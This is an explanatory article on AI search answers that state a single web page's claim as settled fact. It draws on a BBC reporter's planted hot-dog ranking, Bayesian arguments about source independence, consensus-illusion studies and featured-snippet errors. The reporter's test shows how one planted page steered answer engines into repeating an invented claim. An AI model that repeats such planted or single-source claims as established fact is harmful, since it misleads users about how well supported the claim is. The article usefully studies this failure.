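# When AI answers present one source's claim as settled fact

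## What does it mean to present a single source as a settled answer?

An answer engine searches the web and replies to a question with a written answer, either above the usual list of links or in place of it. The best-known example is Google's AI Overview, the summary at the top of its search results. More than a billion people use these summaries, according to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025). Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are also answer engines whenever they search before replying. These systems often word a claim the same way whether it is based on one page or on many pages that agree.

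In February 2026, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested whether a single article published anywhere online could change what AI tools tell people. Lily Ray, who works in search engine optimisation (making web pages rank well in search results), had told him it could, but he found that hard to believe. He wrote a post called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" and put it on his personal website, which he likened to a business card when he described the test in On Point's radio interview *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* He ranked himself first, claiming he had eaten seven and a half hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, an event he had made up. The rest of the list included real reporters, who had given permission, and invented people.

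Within 24 hours, Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking. Gemini's version followed the post almost word for word, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Claude did not repeat it. Landymore, in *It’s Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People*, credits Claude for this, while Gizmodo says Claude may just have been slower to pick up the page. Germain's test doesn't show which explanation is right, and one question isn't enough to rank the products.

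Some answers warned that the ranking could be a joke, depending on when and how someone asked. Germain then edited his post to insist that it was not satire. He told On Point that after the edit, the tools presented the ranking as true for a while. The only change was that he had vouched for his own claim. He said the false answer stayed up for weeks.

Google and OpenAI both objected that nobody asks who the best hot-dog-eating journalist is. The objection is partly fair, since one reporter's stunt can't show how often ordinary users meet an answer of this kind, even if Google has since added attempts to manipulate its AI answers to its spam policies. But the silly example makes the fault easier to identify, because everyone knows the claim had only one source, the reporter who made it up. With an ordinary claim, somebody would have to trace it across the web to find out how many people had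 vouched for it independently.

### From question to answer

Most answer engines use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software fetches documents relevant to a question, and a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, writes an answer from them. Google describes its version in a guide for website owners, which we can use to trace Germain's post through the process.

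Suppose someone asks which tech journalist is best at eating hot dogs. The question assumes that somebody has compared them. The system turns the question into a search query, or sometimes into several at once, a technique Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds leads to separate searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. Fan-out can find more evidence when the web contains it. But the web had almost nothing on competitive eating among tech reporters, so rephrasing the query would have led back to the same post.

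Google's ordinary ranking systems then retrieve pages from its index. The company knew that this step is weak on uncommon searches, where the web may hold little good information. It calls these "data voids", and in March 2025 it reported improvements meant to limit AI Overviews from appearing on them. Germain's post got past these limits eleven months later. At this stage, the software still has information that a careful reader would want, including whose website it is and how many other pages support the claim. A list of search results would have shown the reader much of that. As Germain remarked in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, anyone who visits his site and sees him call himself the world's greatest can think "maybe he's biased". Someone who gets only the finished answer can't tell how many pages the search found.

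Next, the model writes the text and leaves out who made the claim. Germain had in effect published his own claim to have won a contest, and the answer engines presented his win as fact. The text can also imply support that the source doesn't have. Germain had published another article about imaginary traffic police who were good at hula-hooping, and Kendra Pierre-Louis searched for the subject while interviewing him for Scientific American. The AI Overview began by stating that several officers "have gained attention" for it, then listed Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland and Officer Maria "The Spinner" Rodriguez of Miami. "Gained attention" implies that the public had noticed these officers, when only Germain, who invented them, had given them any attention.

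The links come last, and they restore part of what the reader has lost. Google's guide describes them as prominent. Meghna Chakrabarti, the host of On Point, asked Google's chatbot-style search, AI Mode, whether the Supreme Court's rulings on the Voting Rights Act were good or bad for American democracy, but the arguments on one side came with only a single tiny link icon, which led to an Instagram page. A more conventional list, including *The Washington Post* and the National Constitution Center, ran down the right of the screen. Her broadcast aired on 27 May 2026, three weeks after *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced changes to how Google shows links. Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search* reported that the changes would put more links near the text they support. Google gave no rollout details for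 most of the changes, so Chakrabarti may have seen the older design.

Links can also mislead readers about how much support a claim has. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, its models identify more supporting pages while generating a response. This suggests that the system found some of the displayed pages to go with the answer, rather than drawing the answer from them. Search Assist, a feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo, reportedly produced an answer that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* records that the answer cited a false article and an unrelated ABC News report. A reader counting links would have counted two sources for a claim that only the false article contained.

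### The two conditions

An AI answer presents a single source as a settled answer only if it makes a single-source claim and words that claim as settled. A single-source claim is one whose support all traces back to one origin. A settled answer states the claim as established fact, without indicating who makes it or how sure readers can be of it.

Several pages can repeat a claim that comes from a single source. After Germain's BBC article came out, Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take his title by publishing a page saying she had won a later contest in Paris, but the AI tool kept naming Germain as champion. He suspects that his claim had more support by then: his own post, the BBC article, which repeated the claim to explain that it was untrue, and a few blog posts. All of these trace back to Germain.

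Either condition can hold without the other. Germain's example of a question that AI handles well is what Plato's big ideas were. Countless sources give the same account, so flat wording suits the answer. When Gizmodo pressed ChatGPT about hot dogs some time after the test, ChatGPT replied that the information online "mainly stems from a single misleading or humorous source" and linked to Germain's post. The claim had no better support than before, but readers could now see how weak that support was.

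An answer that states a claim flatly and adds only a link is harder to classify. Readers who click the link can find out who made the claim, but the wording is as assertive as it would be without the link. Because the second condition concerns wording, the answer still counts as presenting the claim as settled. A definition that accepted a link as enough attribution would count fewer answers as faulty.

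An answer can present a single source as settled even when the claim is true. If South Dakota had held the contest and Germain had won it, an answer based only on his own post would have been right by luck, and its evidence would have been just as weak. Ticong (2026), in *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, warns that an answer can feel more settled to the reader than the information behind it is. This is harder to catch when the information is true, because people rarely check the source of an answer that turned out to be right.

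### Invention, misreading and old information

People tend to call every wrong answer from an AI system a hallucination. The word covers several kinds of error with different causes, and a fix for one may not help with another.

The word best fits invention, where no source contains the claim and the model has pieced together something that "sounds right, but it's not correct", in the words of Chirag Shah, a professor interviewed for AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results*. The hot-dog question produced a mild example. When Gizmodo first asked ChatGPT for the best hot-dog eater among tech reporters, ChatGPT had no data to offer and instead generated a ranking with the journalist Kara Swisher in first place. It presented the ranking as hypothetical, which made it harmless. Without that label, it would have been an invented result about real people that could not be traced to any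 page.

An answer engine misreads a source when the page it cites exists but doesn't support the claim. An engine that cited Germain's BBC article as proof of his title would be misreading it, because the article explains that the title is fake. Information is outdated when the engine accurately reports a page that was correct when it was written but no longer is.

Germain's test involved none of these. The page existed, was at most a day old, and contained exactly what the answers repeated. Google also distinguishes these problems in its 2025 document. It warns that AI Mode may confidently present inaccurate information, which it calls hallucination, and that it may misinterpret web content or miss context. It also warns that searches for unusual things may produce odd responses because the answers reflect whatever relevant information is on the web, which is the warning closest to what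 Germain exploited.

Satire is hard to classify. In February 2025 an AI Overview cited an April Fools' story about microscopic bees powering computers as though it were factual. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, treats this as a hallucination. On the narrower usage, which covers only invented claims, the error was a misreading of the page's purpose, because a page about the bees did exist. If that story was the only origin of the claim, the answer also presented a single source as settled.

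### When one source is enough

Many single-source claims deserve to be stated without hedging. If an official register lists a company as incorporated, the entry settles the question, because registration is generally how a company comes to exist in law. A second website confirming it would add nothing, and probably took the information from the register.

A shop's opening hours work in a similar way. The owner sets them, so the hours on the shop's own website are more an announcement of a decision than a report about the world. Google invites businesses to supply such details through its Business Profiles. The hours can still become outdated, and Germain advises against relying on AI for information about local businesses and other things that change quickly. But the problem then is the age of the information, and five directories that had all copied last year's hours would be no better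 than one.

A single source is enough here because it has authority over the particular fact, but that authority doesn't extend to everything else it publishes. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) describes encountering this difference by accident. He and his colleagues at ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, were about to publish a story on John Calce, a Texas businessman they had come to see as a struggling entrepreneur. Then they looked up another company he had incorporated, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, whose website described a multinational with more than 850 employees and 28 million barrels of oil storage across six hubs around the world. For a moment Elliott thought his team had missed a major business.

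Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals was a real company with a fictional website. The reporters could find no trace online of the chief executive or chief technology officer named on the site, and the phone numbers listed online for the company matched those of a Houston baklava caterer, a Dallas-area taxi service and an obstetrician's office. A company is the best source for its own opening hours, but this company's website was worthless as a source for the size of its workforce, which somebody would have had to count and which a website can misstate. An answer engine could properly have stated that the company exists based on the incorporation record alone, but if it had only the website, it could properly have written only that the website claims 850 employees.

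## How much is one source worth, and when do two count for more?

An answer is overconfident when its wording makes a claim sound more certain than the evidence warrants. Bayes' rule, the probability formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, gives one way to work out how much certainty is warranted.

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A claim with a probability of 0.2 has odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. When a source asserts the claim, multiply the odds by the source's likelihood ratio, which is how much likelier the source is to make the claim if it is true than if it is false:

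odds after = odds before × P(source asserts it, if true) ÷ P(source asserts it, if false)

Suppose a claim has a 0.2 probability of being true before we find a web page that asserts it, and a page of this quality would assert the claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1 and the probability rises to 0.5. The page has more than doubled the probability, but an answer engine that stated claims like this one as fact would still be wrong half the time. Its wording would be badly calibrated, meaning that the confidence it expressed would not match how often its statements were true.

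How much a second page adds depends on how it came to agree with the first. If it is as reliable as the first and reached the claim independently, it multiplies the odds by 4 again, raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.8. If it copied the first page, it would have made the claim whether or not the claim was true, so its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.5.

Often nobody knows whether the second page copied the first. If there is an even chance that it did, the second page repeats a true claim with probability 0.9, since a copy always agrees and an independent page agrees with probability 0.8. It repeats a false claim with probability 0.6, since an independent page then agrees with probability 0.2. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, which raises the probability that the claim is true only from 0.5 to 0.6.

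| Second page | Likelihood ratio it adds | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, asserts the claim | 4 | 0.80 |
| Even chance of having copied | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Pure copy | 1 | 0.50 |
| Independent, covers the subject but does not assert the claim | 0.25 | 0.20 |

In the last row, a page that would probably have mentioned the claim if it were true, but doesn't, returns the probability to what it was before the first page. Pages that may be copies raise the probability slowly. Three of them on top of the original bring it to 0.77, and only with a fourth does it pass the 0.8 that one independent page would have given.

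The starting probability matters just as much. The same page that lifts a claim from 0.2 to 0.5 lifts an unsurprising claim from 0.9 to 0.97, and a very surprising one from 0.01 to only 0.04. So an answer engine can reasonably repeat an ordinary page's claim if it is unsurprising, but should be much more cautious about repeating a startling one. A single source can also settle a doubtful claim if it is good enough. Getting from 0.2 to 0.95 takes a likelihood ratio of 76. Four independent pages of the quality in the example would supply that. One company register would too, if it lists nearly every incorporated company and almost never lists one that doesn't exist.

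### Where the numbers come from

Nobody can look up the likelihood ratio of a web page, but the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered how a layperson might estimate something like it. *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) is about how someone with no knowledge of a field can choose between two experts who disagree. The layperson usually can't judge the technical evidence, but may be able to judge the people offering it.

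Goldman thinks an expert's past performance may be the best guide. He argues that laypeople can judge it because some claims they can't check when an expert makes them become easy to check later. His example is an eclipse predicted for Santa Fe in April 2130, which hardly anyone can verify now but anyone there could verify on the day. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right has shown that she is more likely to make a claim when it is true than when it is false.

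A source's interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of that gap could arise because companies fund trials of drugs they already have reason to think will work. But to the extent that company-funded studies would have reached favourable conclusions whether or not the drug was good, a favourable conclusion from one of them has a ratio closer to 1. Germain's hot-dog page is the extreme case, because he would have published it whoever was best at eating hot dogs.

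### When agreement adds nothing

Goldman argues that the number of colleagues who agree with an expert means little by itself. His main example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing from hearing one follower or a thousand, even though each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, since they always agree with him. Similarly, a fourth person repeating a rumour adds nothing if all four accepted it uncritically from the same source.

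He backs this up with the odds calculation. Call the two sources X and Y. Their joint likelihood ratio splits into two factors:

[P(X asserts it, if true) ÷ P(X asserts it, if false)] × [P(Y agrees with X, if true) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if false)]

The first factor is what X is worth alone, and the second is what Y adds. A blind follower agrees with X every time, so the second factor is 1 ÷ 1, or 1, and Y adds nothing. The same can be true when Y isn't a blind follower. Suppose Y agrees with X only 40% of the time, whether X is right or wrong. The factor is 0.4 ÷ 0.4, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y adds something only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

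Y can meet that condition in two ways. Y may have reached the conclusion by a separate route, as when two people see the same accident from different windows. Or Y may have started from X's view and tested it by finding and answering objections that X had missed. In both cases, Y might have caught the error if X had been wrong. Goldman concludes that a small group of reliable people who think for themselves can outweigh a larger group who take their views from a few leaders. He wouldn't advise a layperson to side with creationists over evolutionary scientists just because there were more creationists.

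Two sources are independent in this sense if, once you know the right answer, learning what one said doesn't help you predict what the other said. Independent sources can still be correlated. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives the example of two students who each get five out of six logic problems right. Even if the students are independent, they must agree on at least two-thirds of the problems, because both are good at logic.

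Sources can also be dependent without any copying. In one of Barnett's cases, millions of people judge a chicken's sex from the way it struts, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. Even if each person discovered the method alone, anyone who knows the first person's judgement can predict all the others, so a million judgements justify only 90% confidence. If one person disagrees based on the chicken's head movements, a different method that is also 90% reliable, the evidence is evenly balanced. Similarly, many websites could independently take their figures from the same dataset, and a search for copied wording wouldn't find the connection.

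The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that someone who knows nothing about how two sources are related should treat them as independent. His general principle was that a factor can be ignored until there is some reason to think it relevant. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field so often draw on a common third party. His answer seems right for the web too, where copying takes almost no effort. In the worked example, assuming independence by default would give 0.8 to every claim that two pages shared, even when one page had copied it from the other.

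### Repeaters who choose and check

David Coady, another philosopher, thinks Goldman dismisses followers too quickly, because followers choose whom to follow and some choose well. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese survey of the debate, describe Coady's example of a weather forecaster. Sensible people who know her record believe her when she says tomorrow will be cold. Even if they are hopeless at forecasting the weather, they may be good at judging forecasters, and in that case their agreement is a reason to trust her more. Coady calls this ability meta-expertise. He argues that even if most climate scientists took their view of climate change from a few colleagues, they would be well placed to know which colleagues to trust. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds this persuasive.

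Coady extends the argument to rumours. People don't like to look gullible, so they tend to drop implausible stories and pass on plausible ones, and he infers that a rumour usually becomes more credible as it spreads. Alexandra disagrees, because a story can seem plausible when it fits false beliefs people already hold. The accusation that Jews murdered Christian children did so in parts of medieval Europe, and its spread was no evidence that it was true. Alexandra accepts that workplace rumours tend to be accurate, and to become more accurate over time, but he gives reasons specific to workplaces: the subject matters to the people talking, several of them have relevant information, and everyone knows who is unreliable. An anonymous website copying another for advertising revenue meets none of these conditions.

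Coady's book *What to Believe Now* also contains an example of a repeater who didn't check. Coady writes that Tom Ridge, the former US Secretary of Homeland Security, admitted that the Bush administration had manipulated terror alerts for political advantage. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews traces the claim back. Coady cited a blog post, which said only that Ridge was pushed to raise the alert level and saw the push as politically motivated. In Ridge's own memoir, two cabinet colleagues strongly urge him to raise the level, he wonders whether the reason is security or politics, and the level doesn't change. The claim became stronger each time someone repeated it. Someone who found it in both the blog and the book would have had two sources for an admission Ridge hadn't made.

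Replying to Goldman in a 2013 paper that Barnett discusses, Jennifer Lackey distinguishes people who rely on a source blindly from those who assess its reliability, watch for contrary evidence and compare the claim with what they already know. She calls the second kind of reliance autonomous. Barnett explains the difference with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad first double-checks the answer, or only considers whether Beth is good at logic, his agreement is worth something, even though he took the answer from her. If he copies it without doing either, Lackey agrees that he adds nothing.

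A derivative page from a careful newsroom can be stronger evidence than an original page from a mediocre one. In the worked example, suppose the second page takes the claim from the first, but its editor catches half of all false claims and never rejects a true one. The page will then always repeat a true claim but repeat a false one only half the time, so the likelihood ratio is 2 and the probability that the claim is true rises from 0.5 to 0.67. An editor who catches three-quarters of false claims raises it to 0.8, as much as a fully independent page would, and one who catches nine in ten raises it to 0.91.

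Barnett thinks Lackey's examples don't refute the principle she attacks. On his account, Chad's opinion depends completely on Beth's if someone who knew Beth's could have predicted Chad's with certainty. Chad's double-checking adds evidence because he might have found a mistake and disagreed. If he is known never to change an answer after checking it, his checking adds none. Barnett treats the case where Chad vets Beth the same way. Learning that Chad thinks highly of Beth is a reason to trust her answer, but that reason would be just as good if Chad fell ill and missed the exam, so his copied answer adds nothing. Similarly, if a news site is known to reprint everything from an agency it trusts, the site's trust is a reason to believe the agency, but reprinting more stories doesn't strengthen that reason.

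Barnett's prediction test is whether a second page would have said something different if the first had been wrong. It can be applied without knowing what anyone was thinking. A fact-checker's page often would have differed, but a site that automatically republishes other people's text would not. A page that mentions a claim in order to deny it, as Germain's BBC article did, should lower the odds that the claim is true.

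### Sources of unknown reliability

So far the example has treated the quality of each page as known. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann drop that assumption in their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). They model how confidence should depend on three things together: whether sources are independent, how reliable they are, and how plausible their reports are. In the simplest version, each source is either reliable and always right or unreliable and answering at random, and nobody knows which.

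The numbers from the example fit this model if each page has a 60% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable page asserts a claim with probability 0.5 whether or not it is true. A page then asserts a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2, as before. Each report now also changes the estimate of the page's reliability. When one page makes a claim that started at 0.2, the probability that the page is reliable falls from 0.6 to 0.375, because making an unlikely claim is evidence of unreliability. When a second, independent page makes the same claim, both the claim and the first page become more credible. The probability that the first page is reliable returns to 0.6, and a third independent page making the claim raises it to 0.71.

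Coady's reply improves on the guru story by showing that a person can meet Goldman's condition without examining the claim, and the model supports this. Suppose a follower judges only the page, never the claim, and repeats nine in ten reliable pages and three in ten unreliable ones. If the first page's claim is true, the page is probably reliable, and the follower repeats it with probability 0.75. If the claim is false, the page must be unreliable, and the follower repeats it with probability 0.3. The ratio is 2.5, so the repetition raises the probability of the claim from 0.5 to 0.71. This follower discriminates in Goldman's sense, because he is more likely to agree when the claim is true, so Goldman's condition still holds.

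One source consulted twice can sometimes support a claim better than two independent sources, if it really checks again. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) explains this result, which comes from Bovens and Hartmann, using measuring devices. Two positive results normally support a hypothesis better when they come from two devices than from one. But a repeated positive from one device also suggests that it isn't just producing noise, which can matter more if there was strong reason to suspect that it was. Suppose a source has only a 20% chance of being reliable, and says yes one time in five when it isn't. If the hypothesis again starts with a probability of 0.2, two positive results from fresh tests by one such source raise it to 0.64, while one positive result from each of two such sources raises it to 0.56. A website that reposts an article hasn't tested its claim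 again, so this exception doesn't apply to reposts.

In the chapter *Testimony* (2003), Bovens and Hartmann discuss "too odd not to be true" reasoning, where an initially less plausible report from several independent witnesses can earn more confidence than a more plausible one. If two strangers both say that the burglar was carrying a cello, it is hard to see how they could both have made that up. This reasoning depends entirely on the witnesses being independent. When two web pages share a strange, specific detail, copying is usually the first thing to suspect.

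Agreement can't create support where there is none, either. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, describe coherence as raising confidence when reports come from independent and partially reliable sources. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, discusses a group of theorems that philosophers have taken to show that each report must support the claim by itself before agreement can help. The odds calculation shows why for independent sources of known quality, since a hundred pages that each have a ratio of 1 leave the odds of the claim unchanged.

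Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about how much to trust an unknown source. David Hume held that people trust testimony because experience has taught them that it usually matches the facts, so they should trust it only as far as that experience supports. Thomas Reid thought that people are naturally disposed to believe what others tell them, and are entitled to do so unless they have a reason for doubt. On Hume's view, a stranger's word is worth nothing until something supports it, while on Reid's it counts from the start. The dispute affects how much the first page is worth, but it makes little difference to a second page that copied the first, because even a source that deserves belief by default can't be counted twice.

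Real cases soon become too complex for this arithmetic. Pilditch and colleagues distinguish sources that share evidence, sources that talk to each other and sources that merely share a background. Two doctors who agree on a diagnosis might have read the same test result, discussed the patient or trained at the same school, and each possibility needs a different calculation. They argue that the standard Bayesian tools can handle a few sources with known connections but fail, even in principle, for social networks in which everyone may be talking to everyone else. Identifying an overconfident answer doesn't require an exact probability, which no one is going to calculate for a claim on the open web anyway. In the worked example, if the only thing in doubt is how far the second page copied the first, the probability lies between 0.5 and 0.8, and even at 0.8 it is too low to state the claim as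 settled fact.

### How people weigh sources and repetition

People consider who is speaking, at least at first. In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on topics such as whether a nuclear-powered submarine was feasible. Some students saw the submarine article credited to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, while others saw the same text credited to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Immediately after reading, a net total of about 23% of readers had moved towards the article's position when the source was trusted, compared with about 7% when it was distrusted.

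Four weeks later the difference had disappeared. The trusted sources had lost some of their influence and the distrusted ones had gained some, a delayed gain that psychologists call the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss proposed that readers remember what an article said but stop connecting it with where they read it. Later experiments have produced the delayed gain only under some conditions. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that a reader who discounts a weak source today will still discount it next month.

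People seem to find it harder to take into account whether sources depend on each other. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) compared a true consensus, in which several primary sources independently reached the same conclusion, with a false one, in which many reports all relied on a single primary source. Across four experiments, participants were equally confident in both, even when they had just said that a true consensus was more believable.

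Equal confidence is a mistake by the standard of the odds calculation, but participants might have given the copies too much weight or the independent sources too little. Saoirse Connor Desai and colleagues investigated the second possibility in a 2022 study, which Nazaroff (2022) summarised for the University of New South Wales in *How can we get better at discerning misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* They suspected that people assume different experts have used the same data or methods. If the researchers were right, participants were reasoning sensibly from a false assumption, because several experts who share data or methods aren't worth much more than one.

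Their first experiment repeated the earlier design, with articles for and against a made-up tax policy, and found the same illusion. But when the researchers told participants that the sources behind the true consensus had used different data and methods, participants found the true consensus more convincing than the false one. The researchers then tested election polling, where people might be more familiar with the value of separate evidence. Two hundred participants read invented Twitter posts about an election in a fictional country, some based on several pollsters and some repeatedly citing one pollster. When the pollsters' independence was made clear, participants trusted the several pollsters more than the single one. The result held in another experiment with 365 people, whether the posts came from news outlets or from individuals endorsing the polls with emojis.

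People can discount repetition when someone explains how the sources are related, but that seldom happens outside the laboratory. Nazaroff reports that more than 80% of blogs denying climate change repeat claims from one person who presents himself as a polar bear expert. A reader of five of those blogs would have to notice his name each time and remember it to realize that the claims came from the same person.

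Experiments suggest that many people don't distinguish independent agreement from repetition of the same source without help. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 American adults each judged 60 real claims in mock social media posts. Nearly all of them moved towards whatever the posts agreed on, and most were insensitive to whether the people posting had used the same sources. A minority found independent agreement more persuasive. The number of posts may also matter. In two experiments described in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, participants gave dependent and independent agreement about equal weight after a few posts, but gave independent agreement more weight as the posts accumulated. This is discouraging for AI answers that rest on two or three pages, because people failed to tell the difference when there were only a few posts.

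In *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, Pillai and Fazio studied the illusory truth effect, the tendency to find a statement more believable after seeing it before. Their three experiments, with 718 participants in all, scattered repeated news headlines among unrelated ones, much as a social media feed does. Repetition made the headlines seem truer, and it made no difference whether one user had shared a headline several times or several users had shared it once each, nor whether the wording stayed the same. The headlines were all true, so believing them wasn't an error. But familiarity was enough to raise belief, whereas to benefit from the variety of sources, participants would have had to remember who had shared what and treat it as a sign of agreement.

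Participants in Connor Desai's study gave repeated claims some extra weight even when they knew that the source was the same, and she offers two explanations. One is familiarity, which has nothing to do with evidence. The other is that people may assume a source gets repeated because it is the best one available. If several news channels interview the same expert, they may each have concluded that this expert is the most qualified person to ask. This is Coady's argument again, and it can justify the extra weight if the channels did compare experts before choosing.

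The second experiment in *Any consensus will do*, an earlier version of the Yale research, bears on that defence. It played down the expertise of the secondary sources, which should have made their choice of whom to repeat less informative. Participants were still as confident in the false consensus as in the true one. Some of them may have had a good reason to trust repeaters in general, but they kept trusting them when that reason was much weaker.

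## What did Google's featured snippets show before AI answers?

Google began answering questions from single web pages in January 2014, ten years before it launched AI Overviews. For some searches, it showed a featured snippet, a box above the ordinary results with a passage copied from one page. No language model rewrote the passage, and the page's title and address appeared with it. Readers can therefore see where a snippet comes from, whereas someone has to work out which pages an AI answer came from and how much each contributed.

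Google shows a snippet in the same box whether thousands of other pages agree with its claim or no other page makes it. One of Google's own examples has a widely supported claim, an explanation of why the sky is blue that any physics textbook would back up.

### One page, one passage, one reply

An ordinary search result gives a page's title first and a short description under it. A featured snippet puts a passage from the page above the title. According to Google's help page, the company picks passages by how well they answer the question and how helpful they are, and usually shows only one snippet.

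Google drew featured snippets from pages that already ranked well. Strzelecki and Rutecka (2019), in *Featured Snippets Results in Google Web Search*, examined 163,412 Polish searches that produced a snippet. The top-ranked page supplied 49% of the snippets, and nearly all the others came from the rest of the first ten results.

In 2018 Google wrote that it didn't mean featured snippets to be anyone's only source of information, since the ordinary results still appeared below them. Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2022) found in *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users' Credibility Judgements* that people tend to overestimate how credible snippets are, so readers may rely on them more than Google intended.

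Google Home, a voice-activated speaker, read the featured snippet aloud without the other search results. It introduced the passage with "According to" and the name of the source, and put a link in a phone app. Danny Sullivan, the journalist who founded the website Search Engine Land, found this useful. When he asked whether his guinea pig could eat grapes, he got an immediate reply. But in Search Engine Land's *Google's "One True Answer" problem*, from March 2017, he argued that "According to" wasn't enough of a disclaimer for what was really a guess.

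Apple's Siri often showed people a list of web results instead of speaking one answer, according to *Reliability of Commercial Voice Assistants' Responses to Health-Related Questions*. The researchers wanted Apple to speak more answers aloud, because a list is little help to people whose hands are full or who have a disability that makes a screen hard to use.

### The failures of 2017

Peter Shulman, a historian at Case Western Reserve University, was lecturing on the revival of the Ku Klux Klan in the 1920s when a student asked whether President Warren Harding had been a member. Shulman thought it unlikely because Harding had favoured anti-lynching legislation. Another student then checked his phone and said that Harding and four other presidents had been Klansmen, a claim Google had put in a box at the top of its results.

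Adrianne Jeffries traced the passage in The Outline's *Google's featured snippets are worse than fake news*. Google had copied it from Trent Online, a Nigerian news site, which had taken the article from iloveblackpeople.net. The article cited only David Barton, whom Jeffries describes as a Christian nationalist pseudo-historian, and KKK.org. The museum in Harding's former home said that the Klan had made up the claim about Harding and that he had denied it. Shulman said there was no reason to believe the claim about McKinley, Wilson or Coolidge either. Truman had met with Klansmen, but he later opposed the Klan.

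If the museum is right, the claim about Harding began with an organisation that stood to gain from it whether or not it was true, so the organisation's word was almost no evidence for it. The snippet named Trent Online as its source. A reader who checked would have found what looked like a newspaper, at least two steps removed from the organisation that first made the claim.

In another error, Google declared in 2014 that Barack Obama was king of the United States, based on a Breitbart article. After Search Engine Land reported the mistake, Google began using that report as its source for the same claim, and was still doing so in March 2017. Google had misread the report, which mentioned the claim only to mock it.

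That same month, Sullivan asked Google whether Obama was planning a coup. Google answered in a featured snippet that he was, and Google Home read the snippet aloud. An ABC News story debunking the rumour appeared further down the same page of results. Google had therefore retrieved the contrary evidence, but the snippet had room for only one passage.

Sullivan reviewed many such cases and thought few were deliberate manipulation. He blamed bad guesses by Google's software. Google largely agreed a year later, writing that it hadn't given enough weight to pages' authority for "rare and fringe queries".

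Most snippets were much better than these. Jeffries found that Google correctly answered that vaccines don't cause autism, and Google cited a test by the marketing agency Stone Temple that found 97.4% accuracy. That test also covered facts from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database that Jeffries considered very reliable, so the figure for snippets alone may have been lower. Sullivan put Google's traffic at over 5 billion searches a day, with snippets on about 15% of them. At that volume, even a 2.6% error rate would mean roughly 20 million wrong snippets a day.

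Although unhedged wording suits a set of answers that are right 97% of the time, the average also hides the main fault. Google showed its answer about the coup in the same kind of box as its answer about vaccines, without indicating that it had much less evidence for the coup.

Some errors were much harder to spot. In KASU's *Seeking Online Medical Advice?* (2017), the radio reporter Jacob Margolis, whose wife was pregnant, looked at Google's answer to whether pregnant women can eat eggs. The snippet, from a site called Mom Junction, correctly advised cooking eggs until they were solid, but added that salmonella poisoning "will not harm your baby". Leena Nathan, an obstetrician, told Margolis that such an infection can cause a miscarriage. When he contacted Mom Junction, the site changed "will not" to "unlikely", and Nathan agreed with the new wording. The certainty of Google's answer had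 depended on one website's wording. Margolis also asked Google how many snippets might be wrong, and the company couldn't tell him.

### Good sources, misleading answers

The most reassuring evidence is that many snippets came from Wikipedia. Its articles usually draw on many references, so a snippet from one may have much broader support than the single link suggests. In Strzelecki and Rutecka's Polish data, Wikipedia supplied 48,242 of the 163,412 snippets, or about 30%. The next most common site, a health portal called Medonet, supplied 2,352. Wikipedia was also the most common source in every language in their larger study, *Featured Snippets Comparison in Six European Languages* (2021), which covered 743,798 searches.

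Strzelecki and Rutecka concluded from the sites' high rankings that the answers were very likely correct, but they didn't check the answers. High ranking is weak evidence of accuracy, since the Klan article also reached the box by ranking highly.

Results for health searches were more mixed. *Dr. Google Will See You Now* (Scull, 2020) looked at the ten most common health searches of 2018 and found that quality varied both between sources and within the same source. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) cites this small study as showing mostly reliable websites, such as the Mayo Clinic's, while *The accuracy and completeness of drug information in Google snippet blocks* (Nguyen, 2021) cites it as showing unreliable ones.

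In December 2019, Nguyen asked Google six questions about each of ten prescription drugs, and two pharmacists compared 46 of the resulting snippets with the patient guides approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They scored each snippet's accuracy and completeness from 1 (less than 25%) to 5 (100%). The averages were 2.40 for accuracy and 1.87 for completeness. Every snippet about how to take a drug scored 1 on both.

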